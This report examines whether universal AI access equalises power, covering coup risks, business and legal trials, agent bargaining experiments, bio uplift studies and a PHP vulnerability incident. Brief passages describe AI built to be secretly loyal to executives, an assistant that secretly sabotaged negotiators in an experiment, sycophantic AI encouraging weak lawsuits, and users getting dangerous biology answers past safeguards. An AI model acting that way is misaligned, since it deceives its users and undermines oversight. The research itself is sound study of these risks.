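In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the extreme result of a private advantage, a small group taking over a country. They think this would be hard if everyone had the AI capabilities most useful for seizing power, because others could resist. This supports the basic idea behind universal access, but they expect access to the best AI to become narrower.

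They expect fewer companies to be able to afford the most advanced AI, and governments might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. The leading project could then pull far ahead once AI did all the research. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after that point, better software alone would produce as much progress as three recent years. In that case, a four-month lead would be like the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson's estimate is one researcher's forecast, but it shows why a delay that seems harmless now might later be decisive.

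Access could also narrow within a company. Many employees now need the newest models for their research. If AI replaced these employees, only a few executives might still have access, and they might demand versions without the usual restrictions. They could use these to plan a seizure of power, hack military robots or build AI systems that were secretly loyal to them. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out.

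Davidson and his co-authors want to share each capability as widely as its dangers allow:

- **Strategy:** usually with everyone. If public release would be too dangerous, the company should still give access to its employees and board, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
- **Hacking:** first with the people who protect critical systems, then more widely.
- **AI research:** with the company's employees and outside auditors, so that they can detect secret loyalties.
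- **Weapons development:** not widely, but with several government bodies overseeing it.

Strategic advice is the closest of these to what a superhuman advisor would offer, and it is the one they most want the public to have. For the others, sharing among institutions is a compromise between a monopoly and giving everyone a weapon. Each new institution makes a coup harder, but it also gives thieves another place to steal from and creates a group of insiders with better AI than everyone else.

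Anthropic tried something similar in 2026 with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic gave privileged access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and the bank JP Morgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their defences. It makes sense to start with companies whose systems so many people depend on, but doing so also gives a private advantage to firms that are already powerful.

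Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards before seizing power. They think the safeguards would still help, partly because a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. How much they help depends largely on whether the institutions are independent of one another. A president whose party controls the legislature and who appoints the heads of the government's AI safety institute could control three of the institutions. Giving access to an opposition party or a foreign government would limit that president's power more than giving it to another government agency.

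## Experiments that give unequal people the same AI help

Universal access to the same AI will make power more equal only if people who start with less gain more from it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly gave 322 of 640 small business owners, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, a GPT-4-based business mentor that they could question over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The other 318 got a training guide, which only one owner mentioned when describing changes to the business.

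The owners then reported their revenue and profits over two months. On average, the mentor made no clear difference. According to the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that started below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the mentor, while those above it may have done over 15% better. At those rates, a strong business that used to earn three times as much as a weak one would earn about 3.8 times as much. This is worse for equality than the contest model predicts for equal advice, whether advice multiplies strength or adds to it.

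The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. In the 2024 draft, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger group ran from just below zero to twice the best estimate. But the difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects at once.

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each on average. A program trained to tell the two groups apart by their questions did no better than guessing. But the owners followed different advice. Among weaker owners without the mentor, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the mentor raised this by about 12 percentage points. Discounts and advertising can lose money if they don't bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often picked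 ideas that suited their own business. One began renting out gaming accessories at a cybercafe, and another found a different power source to use during blackouts. The researchers conclude in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that the stronger owners had better judgement about which advice to ignore.

Judgement may be only part of the explanation, because the stronger owners probably had more money. An owner needs cash to buy gaming accessories but not to cut a price. The trial varied only who had the mentor, so it can't separate the effect of good judgement from that of being able to pay for good ideas. A trial that gave some owners the mentor, some a cash grant and some both would help. The distinction matters because superhuman advice could make up for an owner's poor judgement but not for a lack of cash.

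The trial also covered a narrow range of wealth. Most of the businesses made between $15 and $340 a month, and the typical owner was 26 and had a college degree. The trial doesn't show how a street vendor would fare against a supermarket chain if both had the same advisor.

### Tasks where the AI's answer is ready to use

Earlier studies had mostly found that AI narrowed the gap between workers. Two of the best known, both from 2023, were Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's on customer support and Noy and Zhang's on business writing. Otis and colleagues reviewed this research and found average improvements of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical worker above roughly 65% of their peers, with the largest gains among people who had been doing worst.

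A support agent or copywriter can often use the AI's answer as it is, so a beginner can produce nearly the same work as an expert. But someone running a business has to choose among many suggestions, some of them bad. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the earlier levelling effect would persist if AI agents ran whole workflows with little human input. If they are right, the most encouraging evidence for the strong version comes from a way of using AI that may not last.

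A trial's result can also depend on what the researchers measure. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) followed 52 entrepreneurship students at four sites. The 36 who practised with AI averaged 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for the other 16. The effect is fairly large, but the sample is small, and nobody knows whether the better plans would have made more money. The Kenyan researchers would have missed the harm to weaker businesses if they had graded the mentor's advice instead of tracking profits.

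Higher profits don't always mean more power. A shopkeeper who earns 15% more can live better and may be able to refuse a bad deal from a supplier. But if her landlord raises the rent by the same amount, or every rival shop improves as much as hers, her position is no stronger. Trials of AI help usually measure the quality of people's work, occasionally their income, and almost never whether they can get their way when someone else wants something different.

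### Law students with and without AI

Legal work tests Zuckerberg's prediction about superintelligent lawyers more directly, because it is used in disputes that one side can lose. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Sixty law students each did four tasks, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. Graders marked the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did improve, the least skilled students gained most.

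Newer models also improved the work itself. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and other researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students did six tasks, two without AI and two with each tool. Both tools significantly raised the quality of the work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% across five tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much made-up material as work done without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced more made-up material.

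A 2026 trial with about 100 law students, summarised in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, found even clearer signs of levelling. Students who used AI to combine legal sources did 50% to 70% better than those who didn't, and they kept an advantage on the next task, when nobody could use AI. Finally, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this may be chance, since a draft that got a lucky high mark the first time would tend to get a lower one the second time anyway, and no group revised without AI for comparison.

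PulseAugur's *GenAI training boosts legal analysis productivity* describes a trial that varied 164 law students' ability to use AI. Those who got AI without training wrote shorter answers and made more mistakes, but brief training reversed this. That is good news for universal access, since giving everyone a short lesson is much cheaper than giving everyone money or a law degree.

All of these participants were law students, so the trials compare better students with worse ones. That gap is much smaller than the one between a company's lawyers and a tenant who has never read a statute. None of the trials put two sides against each other to see who won.

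### Going to court without a lawyer

Court records are harder to interpret than an experiment, but they involve real opponents and real stakes. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of non-prisoner civil cases in American federal courts involving people without lawyers stayed at roughly 11% for about two decades, then rose to 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing a sound complaint is much of the work, and barely appeared in patent or securities cases. The number of cases brought by lawyers didn't fall, so many of the new plaintiffs might not have sued otherwise.

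AI may not be the main reason more people are representing themselves in court. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and to federal agencies that abandoned consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. It also argues that self-representation rose from 10% to 14% of cases between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT. That figure is hard to reconcile with *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), which puts the share between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades.

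Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, also compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Prisoners presumably have much less access to AI. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 after an adjustment for earlier trends. This makes a change in the courts themselves a less likely explanation for the increase. It doesn't rule out debt as the cause, since debt would mostly affect people outside prison.

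The complaints themselves are better evidence that people are using AI. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 of them, some by lawyers and some by people without lawyers, through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law distrusts such software, which may well miss text that people have edited. But the software raised so few false alarms on the older complaints that the increase is probably real.

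Easier filing has changed the number of cases much more than their outcomes. The table shows Shah and Levy's figures for the outcomes of cases that involved a self-represented party and ended within 180 days.

| How the case ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed it | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented party lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
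| The self-represented party won a judgment | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Georgetown Law sees the extra settlements and fewer lost judgments as a possible improvement that Shah and Levy overlooked. But a plaintiff also loses when a judge dismisses the case, and dismissals and lost judgments together fell only from about 79% to 76%. The larger change was in the number of settlements, which rose from about 390 to over 900 every three months because so many more people sued. Some of those people got something they would not have got without suing, though a settlement can be generous or nearly worthless.

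*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that seemed AI-written with those that didn't. The AI-style complaints cited about 6.0 legal sources per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the others. Yet among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-style complaints and 53.6% of the others. People who filed AI-style complaints also won a smaller share of judgments, but that comparison means little because it rests on about three wins.

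This doesn't mean AI made anyone's case worse. When writing a complaint becomes easy, more people with weak cases will file one, and an AI that tends to agree with its user may encourage them. Judges also care less about the number of citations than about whether the facts support the claim. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026), from a Minneapolis firm that defends such cases, describes filings that looked increasingly professional but remained legally unsound. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*, a self-represented litigant in Missouri had to pay $10,000 after submitting fake citations generated by AI.

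Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened "access to drafting" without a matching increase in access to remedies. He adds that being heard can matter to people even if they lose. But most of the people who gained this access were not the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver of the $405 court fee fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with his filing counts, this implies that roughly three-quarters of the additional cases came from people without a waiver.

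A superhuman advisor might do much better. Zhang and colleagues report that in October 2026 the best AI fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in one demanding test of legal work. A better system could find the facts that a complaint needs, avoid inventing citations and tell people when they have no case. The share of complaints dismissed might then fall sharply, partly because people with hopeless cases would not file them, although defendants would have the better system too.

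### When the other side has help too

People who use AI for legal advice still seem to do worse when their opponent has a lawyer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined posts by Reddit users who had used AI this way. They described a good outcome in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% where the opponent had one. The gap is only weak evidence that AI advice doesn't make up for lacking a lawyer, because people may post about successes more than failures, and companies may hire lawyers mainly for cases they expect to win.

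Litigants with and without lawyers are now producing more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted the entries that courts recorded in the first 180 days of each case. From the years before AI to mid-2025, the average rose 38% in cases with a self-represented party and 23% in cases where everyone had a lawyer. Cases took about as long as before and ended in much the same ways. This fits Jeremy Daly's worry about endless AI-drafted motions.

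But the ability to make a dispute expensive is a form of power. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, one lawyer said that self-represented opponents using AI answered her filings within an hour. A company that pays its lawyers by the hour may prefer to settle with such an opponent. AI would then give an ordinary person leverage over a company, though someone with a false claim could use the same leverage. It would shrink if the company's lawyers also became cheaper.

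The Kenyan trial couldn't detect effects like these, because most of the owners' competitors didn't have the mentor. If a cybercafe used the mentor to win customers from the one next door, the trial's results included the gain but not the neighbour's loss. Otis and colleagues checked whether participants had affected one another's results and found this didn't explain the pattern, but the check doesn't cover businesses outside the trial. If every cybercafe had the mentor, part of the 15% gain might disappear.

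Researchers could test this by giving the AI mentor to every business in some towns and to none in others, then seeing which firms gained market share. They would need to wait longer than two months, since it can take years for a business to turn higher profits into a dominant position. In small-claims disputes, they could give AI help to neither side, one side or both.

The American legal market gives an early idea of what happens when clients and firms of every size can buy AI. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest law firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025, although they billed almost no more hours. Demand grew faster at cheaper firms, and firms that earned less per lawyer reported using AI more thoroughly. The researchers think this is because AI makes cheaper firms good enough for routine work, which leaves expensive firms with the clients who care least about price.

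A simple example shows how this could raise prices. Suppose five clients would each pay an expensive firm up to 100 and another five would each pay up to 150. Ignoring costs, the firm does best by charging 100 and earning 1,000 from all ten. If a cheaper rival improves until the first five would pay the expensive firm at most 60, the expensive firm does best by charging 150 and earning 750 from the other five.

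The firm in this example charges more but earns less, so something else must have contributed to the 13% growth. Zhang and colleagues also note that much of the shift towards cheaper firms began before generative AI. So their data don't show that AI strengthened the largest firms, but cheaper legal help hasn't visibly weakened them either.

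## Experiments in which AI agents of unequal quality bargain

The Kenyan and law-school trials measured what people of unequal skill or means gained from AI help. But a company may also have a better AI than its customers, so it matters how much of an advantage the better AI gives. Researchers have mostly studied this by having AI agents bargain with each other over prices, which are easy to measure. Unlike an advisor, these agents make the decisions themselves.

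### An office market with two grades of agent

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited 69 of its employees in San Francisco to trade their belongings through AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anybody.

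Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and didn't know which one they had. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. An item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, a large difference in a market where the median price was $12 and the average was $20. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

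Participants were assigned models at random, so the model probably caused the difference in completed deals. The price estimates are less certain because the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus found more eager buyers, part of its $2.68 advantage came from finding them rather than from bargaining, though its user benefited either way.

The experiment was also small, and the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to make sure people thought of him as nice. Strangers might bargain harder, and a real customer could refuse a deal that the agent would accept. Anthropic sells these models, so it benefits from a finding that better models get better deals.

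### People who didn't notice

People can't refuse a deal for being bad unless they recognise that it is. Anthropic asked the employees to rate the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

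With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The employees may also not have cared about a few dollars on things they wanted to get rid of. But they saw the results of all four runs before answering, whereas a real customer would see only one and have nothing to compare it with.

Keeping a person in charge may not solve this. In a master's thesis on negotiation, Voo (2026) gave some people an AI assistant that secretly worked against them. They did worse in the negotiation, and those who asked it for advice consistently failed to detect the deception. Voo tested deliberate sabotage rather than second-rate advice, but a second-rate advisor would presumably be even harder to spot.

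If customers can't tell that their agent is worse, they won't switch to a better one, and its supplier will have little reason to improve it. A bad deal may not be the agent's fault, though. Pattison and colleagues report that websites often secretly block or degrade agents, and want the law to make websites disclose how they treat them. An independent tester could also send different agents to bargain for the same goods and publish the prices they got.

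### What a weaker agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated bargaining over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew its user's budget and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and three older or smaller models were the weak ones.

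Buyers with a weak agent paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than buyers in deals between two strong agents. Sellers with a weak agent accepted prices 6.9% to 14.1% lower than sellers in those deals. A seller's profit would fall by a larger proportion than the price. If goods that cost the seller 80 would have sold for 100, a 7% lower price cuts the profit from 20 to 13, or by 35%.

These figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a different kind of bargaining, where a simulated buyer and seller agree on how much of a product to supply and what to pay for it. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The table shows the buyer's share of the combined profit when each side used either GPT-5.2 or the weaker GPT-5-mini, both made by OpenAI.

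| Seller's model | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

A buyer facing GPT-5.2 would raise its share only from 35.2% to 37.9% by upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2. A seller facing GPT-5.2 would raise its share from 47.7% to 62.1% with the same upgrade. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. The stronger seller did better mainly by holding out longer.

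If this pattern is general, a mediocre free agent would hurt shoppers less than it would hurt sellers, such as farmers supplying a supermarket chain or workers negotiating their pay. However, in Project Deal a better agent was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers, so the imbalance may depend on the kind of market.

Even a 2% difference in price can matter to a business. Suppose a shop has sales of 100, spends 70 on goods and makes a profit of 5. If its agent pays 2% more for those goods, the shop loses 1.4, more than a quarter of its profit. A rival with a better agent could use the difference to cut prices or open more shops. None of the experiments ran long enough to show whether firms would grow this way.

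### What people bring to the bargain

People can get different results even when their agents use the same model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. Everyone had the same goal, since a better deal meant a bigger bonus, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked. The results still varied at least as much as when people bargained in person.

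Participants' gender, personality and other characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents knew none of these details. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it may be a new source of inequality. Using better models made little difference.

This seems to contradict Project Deal, where the choice of model affected the results but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. The difference may be that Anthropic turned each employee's interview into instructions for their agent, while people in the Toyota experiment had to write a whole strategy themselves. If so, a public advisor could reduce this inequality by interviewing its users instead of relying on them to write skilful requests.

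Other evidence suggests that instructions matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents that used warmer language reached more deals and got better results. An aggressive user might therefore do worse than a polite one with the same model.

The split of profit depended more on how much delay hurt each side than on which model each side had. Liang and Xu told both agents how much delay would hurt each side. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained with each other, the buyer got about 26% of the profit if delay hurt the buyer more, and about 67% if it hurt the seller more. Swapping the models between buyer and seller changed the buyer's share by only about 17 percentage points.

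Outside a simulation, people with savings can usually wait longer. A tenant who needs somewhere to live by Friday is in a weak position however good her advisor is. She could tell it to bargain as if she had plenty of time, and Liang and Xu found that using a false level of patience sometimes helped. But she would still face the same deadline if the landlord called her bluff.

A larger budget can also make an agent bargain less hard. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents accepted worse prices when they had larger budgets, and their discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between budgets. Some agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. Better models should stop making this mistake, so it probably won't disadvantage wealthy users for long.

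### Whether a good enough advisor is enough

Two competent players of noughts and crosses will always draw, so neither can gain from expert advice. If bargaining also has a level of skill beyond which more skill gives no advantage, giving everyone access to an AI at that level would protect them even when others had better private models.

Models above a certain level of capability do seem to avoid disastrous deals. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money. When both sides used the same model and neither was under pressure to settle quickly, the weakest group of models still made loss-making agreements 22.4% of the time. The middle group did so 0.6% of the time, and the strongest group never did. Almost all the bad deals came from two older models that didn't reason before answering.

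But an agent that avoids losses can still get a poor deal. GPT-5-mini made no loss-making agreements in that test, yet it got much worse terms than GPT-5.2 when the two bargained. A public advisor could therefore keep people out of loss-making contracts while those with a better private advisor still took most of the gains.

How much the private advisor could take depends on what other deals are available. In the Toyota experiment, the seller could trade in the car for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to bargain over. A better agent that won an extra 17% of that would gain $680. If the buyer's advisor found someone else willing to sell the same car for $19,000, only $1,000 would be left to bargain over, and the extra 17% would be $170. An advisor that is good at finding alternatives can therefore limit what its user loses to a better bargainer.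 This protection is weakest where power is most concentrated, as in a town with one employer, because there are no alternatives to find.

It is also hard to tell which advisor is better, because an AI that is good at most things may still bargain badly. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models in the supply-chain study, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller against its two leading rivals. Qian and Zhu (2026) compared people, leading language models and specialised bargaining programs. The specialised programs gained the most, while the language models did about as well as people. So in 2026 specialised programs still had an advantage over the leading general models. A company with its own specialised program could have a large edge in negotiations even if the public had an equally good general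 advisor.

More inference compute might also give one side an advantage. When GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer, it reached deals faster, but the division of profit didn't change significantly. Both sides reasoned for longer in that test, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if only one side could pay for the extra compute. None of these experiments tested hundreds of agents on one side against a single agent on the other.

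Researchers could test whether there is a sufficient level by keeping one side's model fixed at the public baseline and having it bargain against a series of better ones. If the baseline model's share of the gains stopped falling after the first few, it would be good enough for that kind of bargaining. Zhu and colleagues did roughly the reverse, matching six sizes of one model against DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions got better deals, but even the largest was small, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit would level off.

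Researchers should also repeat the comparison as models improve, each time matching the public model against one that is about six months ahead. If the public model's disadvantage shrank each time, people would become safer even though they never caught up. If it stayed the same, better public models would help people avoid mistakes but wouldn't improve their position against a stronger opponent. Superhuman models might show either pattern, and we can't tell which from the existing experiments.

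The tests would also need people who could overrule their advisor. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) offered 243 people help from the same superhuman bargaining model, which could advise them, coach them or bargain for them. They preferred the advisor, but groups gained most when they could let the AI bargain for them. Even a capable public advisor might therefore leave its users with worse deals than their opponents, if they ignored its advice while their opponents let an agent bargain for them.

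## Trials and incidents of AI-assisted attack and defence

Someone who follows good advice about making a pathogen could kill a great many people, so researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps users who want to do harm. They can't ask anyone to make a real weapon, so they run uplift trials, in which people of similar skill attempt a harmless task that needs much the same abilities. Some participants can use AI, and the rest have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Uplift is how much better the people with AI do.

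### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on problems from eight sets of tasks related to biological weapons and defence. All the work was on a computer, and the longest problems took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025. They were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

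Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had experts' scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time. The AI models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so novices could gain more from the same models by learning when to trust them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

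Some developers run similar trials before they release a model. Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues. This contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the opposite result, which makes the finding more credible. But earlier uplift trials often had only 8 to 10 participants, and with five people in a group, one gifted person can change the result.

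Other companies also strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the models would help.

### Biology in a laboratory

The largest public trial of practical work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less uplift. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions on which methods or materials to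 use.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute with less interference from safeguards than ordinary users face.

Four people with AI and five without it completed the three central tasks. With so few finishers, AI's effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to making it 2.6 times as high.

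The participants with AI did get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of finishers, which they planned in advance.

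Small gains could compound over a long project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, about 2.7 times as many people would complete all three. An effect that large is unlikely for these models because it is slightly above the top of the trial's confidence interval, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

### Why the two results differ

Both trials used models from about the same time, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. In the computer trial, researchers marked answers, and a novice could often submit what the AI had written. In the laboratory, novices had to use unfamiliar equipment, work carefully with their hands and notice when something had gone wrong. A mistake could ruin several days' work. Similarly, customer-support agents can often use an AI's reply as it is, while the Kenyan business owners had to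 turn advice into a working business.

A written plan can also look right but contain an error that appears only when someone tries to follow it. On one laboratory task, the models often got important details wrong. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of it. By the last week, participants with AI considered it less helpful than they had at the start, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

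A superhuman advisor would make fewer mistakes about details. It might also be better at analysing images, which 60% of the AI group uploaded during the trial. It still could not provide materials or manual skill. The models in these trials are more than a year old, so the laboratory result is better treated as a measure of what AI could do for a novice in the summer of 2025 than as a limit on what it can do.

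Which of the two results is closer to the truth for a real attack matters a great deal. If a thousand would-be attackers each have a 0.01% chance of success without AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. That chance would rise to 13% if AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to about 34% if it made them 4.2 times as likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can lower the barriers to making biological weapons, but that the effect on real-world risk is very uncertain because the practical obstacles remain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

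Neither trial measured how much AI helps defenders. A trial that did would give AI to people who detect outbreaks, screen orders for synthetic DNA or run vaccine studies, and measure how much sooner they finished. Without one, the claim that universal access favours defenders has no experimental support in biology. The existing trials show only that attackers would gain a lot on written tasks and perhaps a little in the laboratory.

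### Hackers and defenders with the same tools

In computer security, researchers can study real attacks as well as run tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI could complete apprentice-level security tasks 50% of the time, up from 10% in early 2024, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This measures what the models can do alone rather than how much they improve a person's performance, but someone with no training could gain a lot from a tool that works at an apprentice's level.

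The *International AI Safety Report* finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their attacks. It is uncertain whether AI has made their attacks more frequent or more severe, because the cause of any change is hard to prove, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*. When the report came out in February 2026, nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That finding is already out of date, because several companies' models have since broken into outside systems during security tests.

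Attackers and defenders use AI to search for software flaws in much the same way. Inside Privacy reports that this makes it difficult to restrict harmful uses without also slowing the people who find and repair flaws. A ban on dangerous questions about software would therefore hinder defenders more than a ban on questions about making pathogens would hinder most doctors.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

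The best-documented test of AI in both attack and defence involved PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. A 2024 audit had pointed to one of two serious flaws in PHP. The developers responsible for its security couldn't agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking other software or causing new problems, and nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security firm Calif reported both flaws to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and two other security firms, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits.

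Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that Calif used AI to help develop working attacks on the flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. These flaws could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

The foundation spent ten weeks preparing repairs in secret and getting them to the largest web hosts. Two days before the public release, rumours began to spread online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and people kept sharing it after the company deleted it. The foundation also says that a software distributor, Chainguard, published the repair early, which gave attackers a chance to study it before most users could install it. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, to 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

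Attackers made their first known attempts to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, before the patches came out, and mass activity began soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Constantin reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked (2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Experts told Greig that most of the attack programs in circulation worked only under ideal laboratory conditions (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*).

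By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers, which researchers leave exposed to watch what attackers do. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that one researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Two security companies had withdrawn reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, and no one else had publicly reported one. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that day that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but that the extent remained unclear.

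A serious attack on real organisations had probably already happened. Three days later, the security company Dream said that a suspected Chinese attacker had broken into 24 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic entering a network, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the attacker identified about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them to 240 targets. Two of the 24 appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government, and the attacker concentrated on those. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report. Another firm, GreyNoise, counted at least six successful attacks using the flaws.

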